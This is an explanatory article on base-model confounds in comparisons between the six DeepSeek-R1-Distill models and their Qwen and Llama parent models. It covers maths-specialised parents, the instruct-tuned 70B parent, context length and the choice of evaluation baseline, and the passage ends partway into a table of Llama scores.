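# Base-model confounds in comparisons of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models

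## The six distilled models and what comparing them with their parents is meant to show

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are six language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside DeepSeek-R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. The six range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by taking existing models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and training them further on about 800,000 samples written by its own larger models. Most of the samples are worked solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. The resulting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

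Anyone can download both a distilled model and its parent, so researchers compare the two and often attribute the difference to learning to reason. That attribution is less secure than it looks because of possible confounds, which are other differences between the compared models that could produce the result. Two of the six distilled models started from models that already specialised in mathematics, and one started from a finished chat model. The Qwen models also show signs of earlier exposure to common mathematics benchmarks, and the 800,000 training samples are not public.

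### From pretraining to distillation

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, its developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a large amount of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues text and may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions. An instruct model has had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the base version of DeepSeek's V3 model scores 58.6 on IFEval, a test of whether a model keeps to the format a prompt demands, while the instruct version scores 86.1.

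Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first step from base to instruct model. The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, and changes the weights so as to lower the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model learns to make the supplied response likely. Reinforcement learning works differently: the model writes its own responses, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. DeepSeek relied on this method for R1, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and the habits of checking and backtracking grew over the course of that training.

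Distillation transfers behaviour from a stronger "teacher" model to a "student". In one common form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. DeepSeek used a simpler method, ordinary supervised fine-tuning in which the response y is text written by one of its own models. The student never sees the teacher's probabilities or receives a reward. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the six models and left that stage to other researchers, although it expected that adding it "could substantially boost model performance". Any difference a comparison with the parent detects is therefore an effect of imitating written reasoning, not of the reinforcement learning that made R1.

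The phrase "distilled from R1" is slightly imprecise because, according to DeepSeek-AI, the reasoning samples came from a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) partway through R1's training.

### The parents and the training settings

A distilled model's parent model is the exact checkpoint that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it. DeepSeek-AI lists the parents in a column headed "Base Model", but the last entry is an instruct model, so it is better not to use "parent model" and "base model" interchangeably.

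| Distilled model | Parent model | Kind of parent | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | maths-specialised base | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | maths-specialised base | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | general base | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | general base | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
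| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | general base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

A maths-specialised base is a base model whose developer continued its pretraining on mathematical text. In all six runs, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, fell along a cosine curve to one-tenth of its initial value. The runs also shared their other settings: two to three epochs (full passes through the data), 64 samples per update, and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The full set holds 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, so one epoch is roughly 12,600 updates and 4.3 billion tokens. This is a small amount of training compared with pretraining, but much more than a light adjustment of style.

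The differences listed in the table also limit comparisons between pairs. Among the Qwen models, the two smaller ones have mathematical parents and the two larger ones have general parents, so a trend that appears between 7B and 14B could come from either size or kind of parent. The Qwen 7B and Llama 8B pairs are close in size, but they differ in the parent's specialisation and the learning rate as well as in model family, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of family.

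DeepSeek has since released at least one more distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In May 2025, DeepSeek made it by training Qwen3 8B Base on chains of thought from R1-0528, an updated R1. The newsletter article *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* lists the fine-tuning data and methods as undisclosed, and gives the parent as "Qwen3-8B", which is Qwen's name for the tuned chat model, not the base.

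### Why researchers use these pairs

DeepSeek-AI offered the distilled models as "a valuable resource for understanding the mechanisms underlying long chain-of-thought" reasoning. They suit interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model and so needs its weights, not just chat access. DeepSeek releases its weights under the permissive MIT licence, and Alibaba and Meta make the parents' weights available too.

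Size matters as well. R1 also has a parent with open weights, DeepSeek-V3-Base, but at 671 billion parameters even one byte per parameter means more than 600 gigabytes of memory for each model. At the usual two bytes, the 1.5B model needs about 3 gigabytes and the 7B model about 14, so a single graphics card can hold a parent and its distilled model together. (The 70B pair is another matter.)

A third advantage is that fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture. A distilled model has the same number and width of layers as its parent, so a researcher can compare layer 12 of one with layer 12 of the other, or subtract one weight matrix from the other entry by entry. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, use this kind of correspondence to study the Qwen models at 1.5B, 7B and 14B. They train a crosscoder, a small network that learns a shared dictionary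 of features from the internal activity of two models at once and gives each feature one vector per model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in the base model and large in the reasoning model, they count the feature as unique to the distilled model.

A distilled model can differ from its parent even when the two share an architecture. DeepSeek notes on its model card that it "slightly" changed the configurations and tokenizers of the models it started from, and it asks users to run the distilled models with DeepSeek's settings. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, so changing it can give two models different inputs for the same sentence. Hugging Face also changed the configuration of the parent model for its open replication, *OpenR1-Distill-7B*. To train on samples of 32,000 tokens, its developers first had to alter how Qwen2.5-Math-7B encodes token positions, so they started from "a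 variant" of the published parent.

Other researchers compare how the models behave. *ReJump* (2025) represents a written chain of reasoning as a tree of steps and the jumps the model makes between them. It compares base, teacher and distilled models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers. In most cases the distilled models' reasoning resembled the teacher's more than the base model's. One would expect this if the fine-tuning had passed on a way of working through problems, and such results make these pairs appealing to study.

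### What the subtraction measures

Write D for a distilled model, P for its parent and Y for any measurement, whether a benchmark score, the average length of an answer or the strength of an internal feature. The base-versus-distill difference is

Y(D) − Y(P).

Comparing a distilled model D with its parent P has one advantage over most comparisons in empirical science, because we can test the same subject with and without the treatment. A medical trial needs a control group because nobody can do this with a patient and a drug, but P is simply D before fine-tuning. The difference in Y between them is the effect of what DeepSeek did to P, at least for the single training run it released. To call that difference "the effect of reasoning training", we must also have the right parent, Y must mean the same thing for both models, and we must know enough about the fine-tuning to justify the name.

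The parent is the easiest of these to check, and published work still gets it wrong. Suppose a researcher uses some other model W in place of P. Then

Y(D) − Y(W) = [Y(D) − Y(P)] + [Y(P) − Y(W)],

and the last bracket, which has nothing to do with distillation, enters the result unnoticed. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a study of how to detect Chinese text written by AI, includes the 7B distilled model to find out whether reasoning distillation helps with the task. It describes the model as Qwen2.5-7B plus reasoning data, with "only the distillation stage" adding anything specialised. The parent is in fact Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so on that description any effect of the extra mathematical pretraining would count as an effect of distillation. The architecture gives no warning, since the study reports the same 28 layers and the same width for the distilled model and the general one.

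NVIDIA's model card for the distilled Llama 8B model gives its base as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek instead names the plain base model. Its documentation, as copied at Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, lists Llama-3.1-8B in the table of parents and "Llama3.1-8B-Base" in the licence notes. A researcher who followed NVIDIA's card would use a baseline that already had chat training, so the difference between the two models would hide much of what the distilled model had gained in following instructions.

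Studies that do not include the parent models have the same problem. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tests how closely language models, including the 1.5B and 7B distilled models, agree with human judgements of word similarity. The paper acknowledges that in these two models "the reasoning component is confounded with the math-focused training of ...".

Whether Y means the same thing for both models is harder to settle. A benchmark score depends on knowledge, but also on whether the model recognises the prompt as a question, stops after answering and puts the answer where the grading program looks for it. A base model can fail at any of the last three even when it can solve the problem. The mismatch can be wider for the two mathematical parents. On the model card for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen (2024) does not recommend the series for tasks other than mathematics. A test of general knowledge or conversation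 therefore measures such a parent outside its intended use, and if the parent scores low, a large gain over that score is hard to interpret.

A token limit that would hardly affect a model with short answers can lower Y(D). *Cat, Rat, Meow* allowed the distilled models 2,000 tokens per answer; some runs got stuck in a loop of reasoning, and 22 per cent of the 1.5B model's answers and 7 per cent of the 7B model's were invalid. The choice of measure can even determine whether distillation appears to help or harm. In *ReJump*, distilled models had lower "success rates" than base models but higher pass@1 (the average share of single sampled answers that are correct), because they generated more, and more varied, solutions.

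DeepSeek's own results do not show how the distilled models compare with their parents, because they do not include the parents' scores, Y(P). DeepSeek-AI reports a pass@1 of 28.9 per cent for the 1.5B model and 72.6 per cent for the 32B model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, compared with 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison tables include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a few reasoning models, but none of the six parents. DeepSeek-AI claims in the introduction that the distilled models surpass "their original instruction-tuned counterparts", but for five of the six, the instruct counterpart is a different model from the parent. Measuring the difference therefore requires running the parents and choosing a prompt, token limit and sampling settings for them.

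The 800,000 samples used for distillation trained the models in more than reasoning. About 600,000 contain reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar work, and some were reused from the training data for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. All of the samples also teach a format in which the model replies to a user, usually starting with a marked-off stretch of thinking. A base model such as Llama-3.1-8B therefore gets its first training as an assistant in the same run as its reasoning training.

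If a distilled model D follows an instruction that its parent P ignores, the cause may be the reasoning traces, the chat format or the general assistant data. The same is true of an internal feature that appears in D but not in P. To isolate the effect of the traces on an outcome Y, researchers would need a third model, C, trained from the same parent with the same format and general data but no long reasoning. They could then compute Y(D) − Y(C). DeepSeek's list of R1 releases includes no such model. The difference researchers can compute, Y(D) − Y(P), reflects the combined effect of the traces, format and general data.

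## The maths-specialised starting points of the 1.5B and 7B models

The base models for the 1.5B and 7B distilled models had a second round of pretraining, on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics, before DeepSeek fine-tuned them. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used much less data, between 9 and 13 billion tokens over two to three passes through the 800k-sample dataset. Comparing each distilled model with its own base model removes much of the effect of the earlier mathematics training, because both models had it. The effect remains when a researcher uses the general Qwen2.5 model as the baseline or ranks these two distilled models against the other four.

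### How Qwen made the two parents

According to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Qwen first continued pretraining its general Qwen2 models on about 700 billion tokens of mathematical text, which produced Qwen2-Math. It then expanded this collection to more than a trillion tokens and continued pretraining the newer Qwen2.5 base models on it to produce Qwen2.5-Math. The Qwen2.5-Math models have 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and DeepSeek used the two smaller ones.

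The text came from code, encyclopedias, exam questions, web pages about mathematics, and problems written by other models. To find the web pages, the team trained a small classifier to tell mathematical text from general text, ran it over large web crawls, and retrained it as the collection grew. They removed near-duplicates and used a small Qwen2 chat model to score the remaining documents for quality. For the larger collection, they added more web pages, books and code repositories, with particular attention to Chinese.

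The model-written problems matter most here because they overlap with what distillation is supposed to add. For the earlier collection, Qwen used its general chat model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to extract and clean up question-and-answer pairs from documents and to write new ones. For the later collection, it also used Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which it had trained on mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The two parents had therefore already learned from mathematics written by a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, which is close to what DeepSeek did to them afterwards. Yang and colleagues do not report what share of the training data this text made up. The parents had already seen step-by-step worked answers, though probably not long solutions like R1's, with their checking and backtracking.

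Qwen also tried to keep benchmark problems out of the data. Its filter looked for training samples that shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with a benchmark item. A sample also had to pass a threshold of 0.6 on the longest common subsequence, which measures how much of two texts matches in the same order when gaps are allowed. If a sample has to meet both conditions, the threshold can only make the filter remove fewer samples, although Yang and colleagues present it as a way to miss fewer cases.

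Qwen names two benchmarks as examples of what its filter for the pretraining text covered: GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. It lists AIME 2024 only for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, which it did not use on the base models that DeepSeek started from. Qwen's account therefore gives no specific assurance that the pretraining text was filtered for AIME 2024, the contest on which DeepSeek's distilled models look most impressive. Other researchers have since found signs that benchmark problems got through the filter.

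### How general the 14B and 32B parents are

The 14B and 32B distilled models are built on general base models, but Qwen also used specialised maths data to pretrain these. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024), it included the training data from Qwen2.5-Math and mathematics written by Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct.

The two kinds of parent thus differ in how much of their training was mathematics. Qwen pretrained the general models on 18 trillion tokens. Even if that included the whole trillion-token maths collection once, it would make up only about one-eighteenth of the total. After general pretraining, the maths-specialised models were trained on a further trillion tokens, almost all of them mathematics, so they may have been trained on some of the same documents twice. A researcher who moves to the 14B pair avoids this concentrated maths training, but the parent still had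 more mathematical training than the word "general" suggests.

Qwen also released general 1.5B and 7B models, so researchers can compare the models before and after each stage of specialisation. For the 7B model, they can run the same test on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The difference between the first two results estimates the effect of the maths training, and the difference between the last two estimates the effect of DeepSeek's distillation. If a change appears mostly between the first two models, it is hard to attribute to reasoning training.

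The estimate of the maths training's effect is only approximate. Qwen's model card lists Qwen2.5-7B as the base of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Yang and colleagues say that they started the previous generation of maths models from intermediate checkpoints of the general models, and they describe the later setup as similar. If they used an intermediate checkpoint again, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started from a close relative of the published Qwen2.5-7B.

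### Context length and position encoding

Distillation also taught these two models to work with longer text. A model's context length is the amount of text it can take into account at once, including its own output. Qwen kept this to about 4,000 tokens throughout the parent models' mathematical pretraining, according to its announcement of the series. DeepSeek fine-tuned on samples of up to 32,768 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an average of 6,094 tokens for the mathematics samples and 7,436 for the programming samples, so the average sample in either subject was longer than any sequence in the parents' mathematical pretraining.

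The reason this matters lies in how the models keep track of word order. Qwen and Llama models use rotary position encoding. Inside each attention head (a unit that compares the current token with earlier ones), the model splits its vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. For a token at position m, pair i turns through

m · b^(−2i/d),

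where d is the number of dimensions in the head and b is a constant, the rotary base. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles counts, so the comparison reflects how far apart they are. Pairs with a small i turn quickly and separate neighbouring words. Pairs with a large i turn slowly and carry information about long distances.

In an attention head with 128 dimensions and a rotary base of 10,000, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. It turns at most 27 degrees in training on 4,096 tokens, but reaches 217 degrees across 32,768 tokens. Of the 64 pairs, 18 do not complete a turn within 4,096 tokens, so longer text produces angles that did not occur in training. The usual remedy is to raise the base. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* explains that Qwen extended the context of its general models from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and raised the base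 from 10,000 to 1,000,000. With the higher base, the slowest pair turns only about 2 degrees over the full length.

Yang and colleagues describe no such extension for the maths-specialised models. DeepSeek changed the configurations of the parent models, so anyone testing the 1.5B or 7B pair on long text should check the rotary base in the configuration files of both the distilled model and its parent.

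This makes it hard to choose a token limit. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, a parent that fails to stop in time will generate text longer than Qwen trained it to handle, and a wrong answer at that length is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. A limit of 4,096 keeps the parent within its trained length but cuts off many of the distilled model's solutions. Restricting the test to problems that both models finish within 4,096 tokens avoids both faults but favours easy problems. Reporting results from more than one of these options is probably best. The 14B and 32B pairs mostly avoid the difficulty because their parents had already been trained at 32,768 tokens.

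### The 7B Qwen model against the 8B Llama model

The two distilled models closest in size are the natural pair to compare for an effect of the maths-specialised parent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the following scores for them. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and the Codeforces rating estimates how a model would rank in programming contests.

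| Benchmark | Distill-Qwen-7B | Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen minus Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 55.5 | 50.4 | +5.1 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 83.3 | 80.0 | +3.3 |
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 92.8 | 89.1 | +3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 49.1 | 49.0 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 37.6 | 39.6 | −2.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 1189 | 1205 | −16 |

The Qwen model leads in mathematics, ties in science and trails slightly in programming, as one would expect if its base model started out stronger only in mathematics. This pattern is more informative than any single score, because an advantage that helped equally in every subject, such as a better learning rate, would not put the same model ahead in one subject and behind in another.

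The maths-specialised base models were well ahead of the Llama base models in maths before distillation. Yang and colleagues tested base models on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.4 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.3. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 49.8, well above Llama-3.1-70B at 41.4. The parents of the 7B and 8B distilled models were 35.1 points apart, while the distilled models themselves were 3.7 points apart. These gaps are not strictly comparable, because DeepSeek used the 500-problem subset and advises against worked examples in the prompt for its reasoning models, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the change.

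On these numbers, the Llama model gained 68.8 points over its parent and the Qwen model gained 37.4. These gains don't show that distillation works almost twice as well on Llama, because the Qwen model had only 44.6 points left to gain and gained most of them. Some of Llama's larger gain may also come from learning mathematics that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already do.

The base-versus-distill difference for the 7B model measures the effect of distilling into a maths-specialised model. The effect on a general model of the same size could be larger or smaller. The contribution of mathematical pretraining would cancel out of the difference if it added the same number of points to Y(D) and Y(P), but this cannot happen near the top of a benchmark, where there is no room for the extra points. A model that knows more mathematics might also make better use of long reasoning, or need it less.

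The pattern in the table does not prove a maths head start, for several reasons. The first is that AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a lead of 5.1 points is about one and a half problems, and the lead in the majority vote is a single problem. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each problem, which keeps the sampling noise to about one point per model at most but does not reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems. If the gap between the two models' success rates varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 20/√30, or 3.7 points. The MATH-500 lead deserves more weight because it is based on many more problems.

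The models also differ in family, and Qwen's general models were already much better than Llama's at this kind of mathematics. The same table by Yang and colleagues includes the previous generation of Qwen models before and after their mathematical pretraining:

| Base model | MATH, general version | MATH, maths-specialised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 21.7 | 44.4 | +22.7 |
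| Qwen2 7B | 44.2 | 50.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2 72B | 51.1 | 60.5 | +9.4 |

Qwen2-Math-7B scored 30.1 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B. The general Qwen2-7B was already 23.9 points ahead, and the specialised pretraining added the other 6.2. If Qwen2.5 followed a similar pattern, most of the Qwen 7B model's initial lead came from the general Qwen model, and DeepSeek could have used the general Qwen2.5-7B and still seen a lead in mathematics. The specialisation matters much more at 1.5B, where it doubled the score.

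The remaining differences are harder to judge. The Llama model is slightly larger, which might help it in programming, and DeepSeek trained the Qwen model at a higher learning rate. Extra mathematics training may also have made the Qwen model weaker in other areas. Qwen2-Math-7B scored 65.7 on a multiple-choice test of science and technical subjects, compared with 67.6 for Qwen2-7B. DeepSeek's published scores are not enough to separate these explanations, which would take experiments that train different base models on the same data.

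### The break in the Qwen size trend

Comparing the four distilled Qwen models does not isolate the effect of size, because the 1.5B and 7B models start from maths-specialised base models and the 14B and 32B models do not. Their AIME 2024 scores rise from 28.9 per cent at 1.5B to 55.5 at 7B, 69.7 at 14B and 72.6 at 32B, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that performance "improves progressively" with the student's number of parameters.

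The models are also unevenly spaced in size. Going from 1.5B to 7B is more than two doublings, while going from 7B to 14B is exactly one, so dividing each gain by the number of doublings gives a fairer comparison.

| Gain per doubling in size | 1.5B to 7B (both maths parents) | 7B to 14B (parent type changes) | 14B to 32B (both general parents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, points | 12.0 | 14.2 | 2.4 |
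| MATH-500, points | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, points | 6.9 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, points | 9.3 | 15.5 | 3.4 |
| Codeforces, rating | 106 | 292 | 176 |

In science and programming, the models gain most per doubling of model size at the step where the parent changes from specialised to general. The increase is largest for the Codeforces rating, which gains nearly three times as much per doubling as in the previous step. The gain per doubling rises modestly on AIME and shrinks on MATH-500. This pattern would make sense if the specialised parents had improved the smaller models' mathematics more than their programming, so that a general parent let programming catch up but added little in mathematics. The evidence is only suggestive, because MATH-500 scores above 90 leave little room for improvement, and the learning rate and the parent's context length also change.

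The majority-vote scores on AIME do not rise steadily with size. They are 52.7 for the 1.5B model, 83.3 for 7B, 80.0 for 14B and 83.3 for 32B. The gap between 7B and 14B is one problem out of 30 and could easily be chance. The 7B model may match the larger models partly because its base model was unusually mathematical. A reader who didn't know this might conclude from the scores that size stops mattering at 7B.

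In the Qwen2 generation, specialised pretraining added far more to the 1.5B model than to the 7B model. If some of that extra gain survived distillation, the 1.5B model's 28.9 per cent on AIME is higher than a general parent of the same size would have given, and the published scores understate the effect of size between 1.5B and 7B. It is safer to compare models with the same kind of parent, 1.5B with 7B or 14B with 32B, but each comparison has only two points, which is too few to fit a curve.

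### A result about word meanings

The confound also affects results unrelated to mathematics. *Cat, Rat, Meow* compares models with people on 2,539 word triplets, where the task is to choose which of two candidate words is closer in meaning to a target word. For "cat", most people prefer "meow" to "rat", while every pretrained model in the study chose "rat". To test a model's internal representations, the researchers feed in each word separately and check which candidate's internal vector is more similar to the target word's. They repeat this at every layer and report how often the best layer agrees with the human majority. An average person agrees with the majority 82 per cent of the time.

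| Size | Distilled model | General Qwen2.5 base | General Qwen2.5 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 7B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

*Cat, Rat, Meow* describes the distilled models' agreement as comparatively low, which is true relative to the instruct models. Compared with the base models, the 7B distilled model is 5 points higher and the 1.5B model is 3 points lower. With this many triplets, the standard error of each figure is about 1 point, so the 7B gap at least is unlikely to be noise. At 7B, distillation therefore appears to lower agreement relative to the instruct model but raise it relative to the base model, and neither of these is the distilled model's actual starting point.

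When the researchers asked the 7B distilled model to state its choice in words and let it reason first, its agreement rose to 0.80, about the same as the 0.79 of the Qwen2.5 instruct model of that size. They speculate that a model able to reason at length has less need to keep meanings in an easily readable form because it can work them out as it writes. However, training on a trillion tokens of mathematics could also have distorted the model's everyday word meanings before DeepSeek's training began. The researchers warn that the two causes are confounded in models with maths-focused parents, and that warning applies to this explanation.

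The missing measurement would take little compute, since it only requires running the same list of words through Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without generating any text. If these parent models scored close to 0.64 and 0.71, distillation would have left this kind of agreement roughly unchanged, and there would be no loss for long reasoning to explain. Scores well above those would give some support to the idea that reasoning models can do without readable word meanings.

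## The instruction-tuned starting point of the 70B model

DeepSeek built its largest distilled model on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The other five started from base models and learned both chat and long reasoning in a single training run. Subtracting the parent's score therefore measures a narrower set of training effects for the 70B model than for the others. The 70B model also complicates studies that use instruct models as baselines, because its instruct baseline and its parent are the same checkpoint.

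### Why DeepSeek used an instruct model

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek chose Llama 3.3 because its reasoning was "slightly better than that of Llama-3.1". It does not explain why DeepSeek used an instruct model, but the reason is probably that Llama 3.3 came in no other form. Meta's documentation page *Llama 3.3* states that "a pretrained version is not available". The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry, last updated in March 2026, also records that no Hugging Face page exists for a base model.

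DeepSeek could have used the base model Llama-3.1-70B instead, which would have matched the other five starting models. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, gives some idea of what DeepSeek would have lost by doing so. Between the 3.1 and 3.3 instruct models at 70B, scores rise from 68.0 to 77.0 on MATH and from 48.0 to 50.5 on GPQA Diamond, while the score on a broad test of knowledge stays at 86.0. DeepSeek does not say which tests it had in mind.

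Llama 3.3 may never have had its own base model. The Hugging Face page for the instruct model lists Llama-3.1-70B as its base, which would make Llama 3.3 a second round of tuning on the older pretrained model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI at the time, also credited new post-training methods for the improvement, in a post quoted in The Stack's *Meta’s new AI model is licensed to help train… your own LLMs*. The text of the model card describes pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens from "a new mix" of public data, but doesn't specify whether this was a new run.

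If the Hugging Face label is right, Llama-3.1-70B can stand in for the missing base model. Running the same test on Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the distilled model would then separate the effect of Meta's tuning from that of DeepSeek's, much as the general Qwen models help isolate the effect of maths training at 1.5B and 7B. The total gap between Llama-3.1-70B and the distilled model is the closest match to the gaps measured in the other five pairs.

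### What Meta disclosed about its tuning

Meta's model card lists two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual form of RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and that model's scores serve as the reward. Al-Dahle also mentioned "online preference optimization". This normally means the model writes new responses during training and learns from preferences among them, but Meta gives no details of its version.

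The tuning data included public instruction datasets and more than 25 million synthetic examples. The Stack counts these among the 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data, but Meta lists them as fine-tuning data. For safety training, Meta combined human-written data from vendors with synthetic data and used language-model classifiers to select good prompts and responses. It included borderline and adversarial prompts, and worked on the tone of refusals and how the model handles harmless requests it might wrongly refuse.

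Meta does not identify the public datasets or the model that wrote the synthetic examples. It also does not say how many examples were about mathematics, how long they were, or how it set up the reinforcement learning. The European Open Source AI Index concludes that the model card does not disclose the training process.

The missing details matter because the synthetic data may have included worked solutions, in which case the parent had already been through something like distillation. The synthetic data has 31 times as many examples as the 800k set, so even a small share of mathematics would mean many mathematics examples. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 77.0 on MATH with no examples in the prompt, while Yang and colleagues measured 41.4 for the Llama-3.1-70B base model with four examples. Some of the 35.6-point gap will come from the different prompts and the instruct model's better answering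 behavior. The rest suggests that Meta's tuning had already taught the model a good deal about solving problems step by step.

### How DeepSeek's training changed an existing assistant

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct already behaved like a chat assistant. DeepSeek's training replaced some of that behavior, most visibly by making the model write out long reasoning before the answer.

It is unclear how much of Meta's tuning survived. DeepSeek used its lowest initial learning rate for this model, two-fifths of the rate for the Llama 8B model, which probably changed the weights less and preserved more of the earlier behaviour. DeepSeek may have chosen the low rate only because of the model's size, rather than to preserve Meta's tuning, since its learning rates for the Qwen models also fall as the models get larger.

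Meta's tuning is most likely to survive in areas that DeepSeek's data barely covered. Meta supports eight languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Chinese, while *DeepSeek-R1* describes its mathematical and general samples as mainly Chinese and English. If the distilled 70B model follows instructions in Thai better than the distilled 8B model does, Meta's tuning is one possible cause and size is another. Similarly, if the 70B model refuses more harmful requests than the 8B model, the difference could reflect Meta's safety training, which the 8B model's parent did not have.

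According to the developers, the 70B model is the only one of the six whose own weights have undergone reinforcement learning at any stage. The parent and the distilled model share this history, so subtracting the parent's score from the distilled model's removes much of its effect. The effect does not cancel in comparisons between the distilled 70B model and the other five.

### What a comparison with an instruct model measures

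Many studies compare a distilled model with an instruct model instead of with the distilled model's parent. This makes sense for anyone choosing a model to use, because a base model makes a poor assistant. It also avoids having to get a base model to answer in a form that a grading program can read. But it doesn't measure the difference between the distilled model and its base.

Let P be a base model, D the distilled model that DeepSeek made from it, and I the instruct model that its original developer made from it. For any measurement Y,

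Y(D) − Y(I) = [Y(D) − Y(P)] − [Y(I) − Y(P)].

The first bracket is the effect of DeepSeek's training on P, and the second is the effect of the original developer's tuning on P. Their difference shows which training produced the higher score, but not whether DeepSeek's training raised or lowered the score, because D was not trained from I.

For the 70B model, I and P are the same checkpoint, the instruct model. The second bracket is therefore zero, and comparing the distilled model with the instruct model directly gives the effect of DeepSeek's training. The invented instruction-following scores below show how this can mislead.

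| Invented scores | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, P | 30 | 80 |
| Instruct model, I | 80 | 80 (same checkpoint as P) |
| Distilled model, D | 70 | 70 |
| Effect of DeepSeek's training, Y(D) − Y(P) | +40 | −10 |
| Effect of the developer's tuning, Y(I) − Y(P) | +50 | 0 |
| Distilled minus instruct, Y(D) − Y(I) | −10 | −10 |

A table of "reasoning versus instruct" results would contain only the last row, and a reader would probably conclude that reasoning training lowers scores by 10 points at both sizes. In this example, only the 70B model lost an ability it already had. The 8B model gained 40 points from DeepSeek's training, though Meta's tuning would have given it more.

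Published scores for the Llama models show the same problem. On mathematics, the distilled 8B model scores 37.2 points above Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (89.1 against 51.9), and the distilled 70B model scores 17.5 points above Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (94.5 against 77.0). The 70B model was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the 17.5 points are its gain over its starting point. The 8B model was trained from the base model and gained 68.8 points over it, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already scores 31.6 points above that base, which leaves a difference of 37.2. The two differences therefore don't show that distillation helped the smaller model about twice as much.

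Measured from their parent models, the 8B model gains 68.8 points and the 70B model gains 17.5, a ratio of almost four to one. This comparison is no fairer, because the 8B gain includes learning to answer questions at all, and the 70B parent had only 23 points left to gain. The prompts and problem sets also differ, as in the earlier comparison on MATH, so all these figures are approximate.

### From the 8B to the 70B Llama model

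DeepSeek distilled only two Llama models, an 8B and a 70B, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Their parent models also differ in Llama version and instruction tuning, and DeepSeek trained the 8B model at a higher learning rate. These differences may contribute to the 70B model's lead on the scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, which is 19.6 points on AIME 2024, 16.2 on GPQA Diamond and 17.9 on LiveCodeBench.

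Meta's scores for its own instruct models roughly separate the effects of size and version. Llama 3.1 8B and 3.1 70B differ mainly in size, while Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B differ only in version. HumanEval tests the writing of short programs.

| Benchmark | 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.3 70B Instruct | Gain from size | Gain from version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
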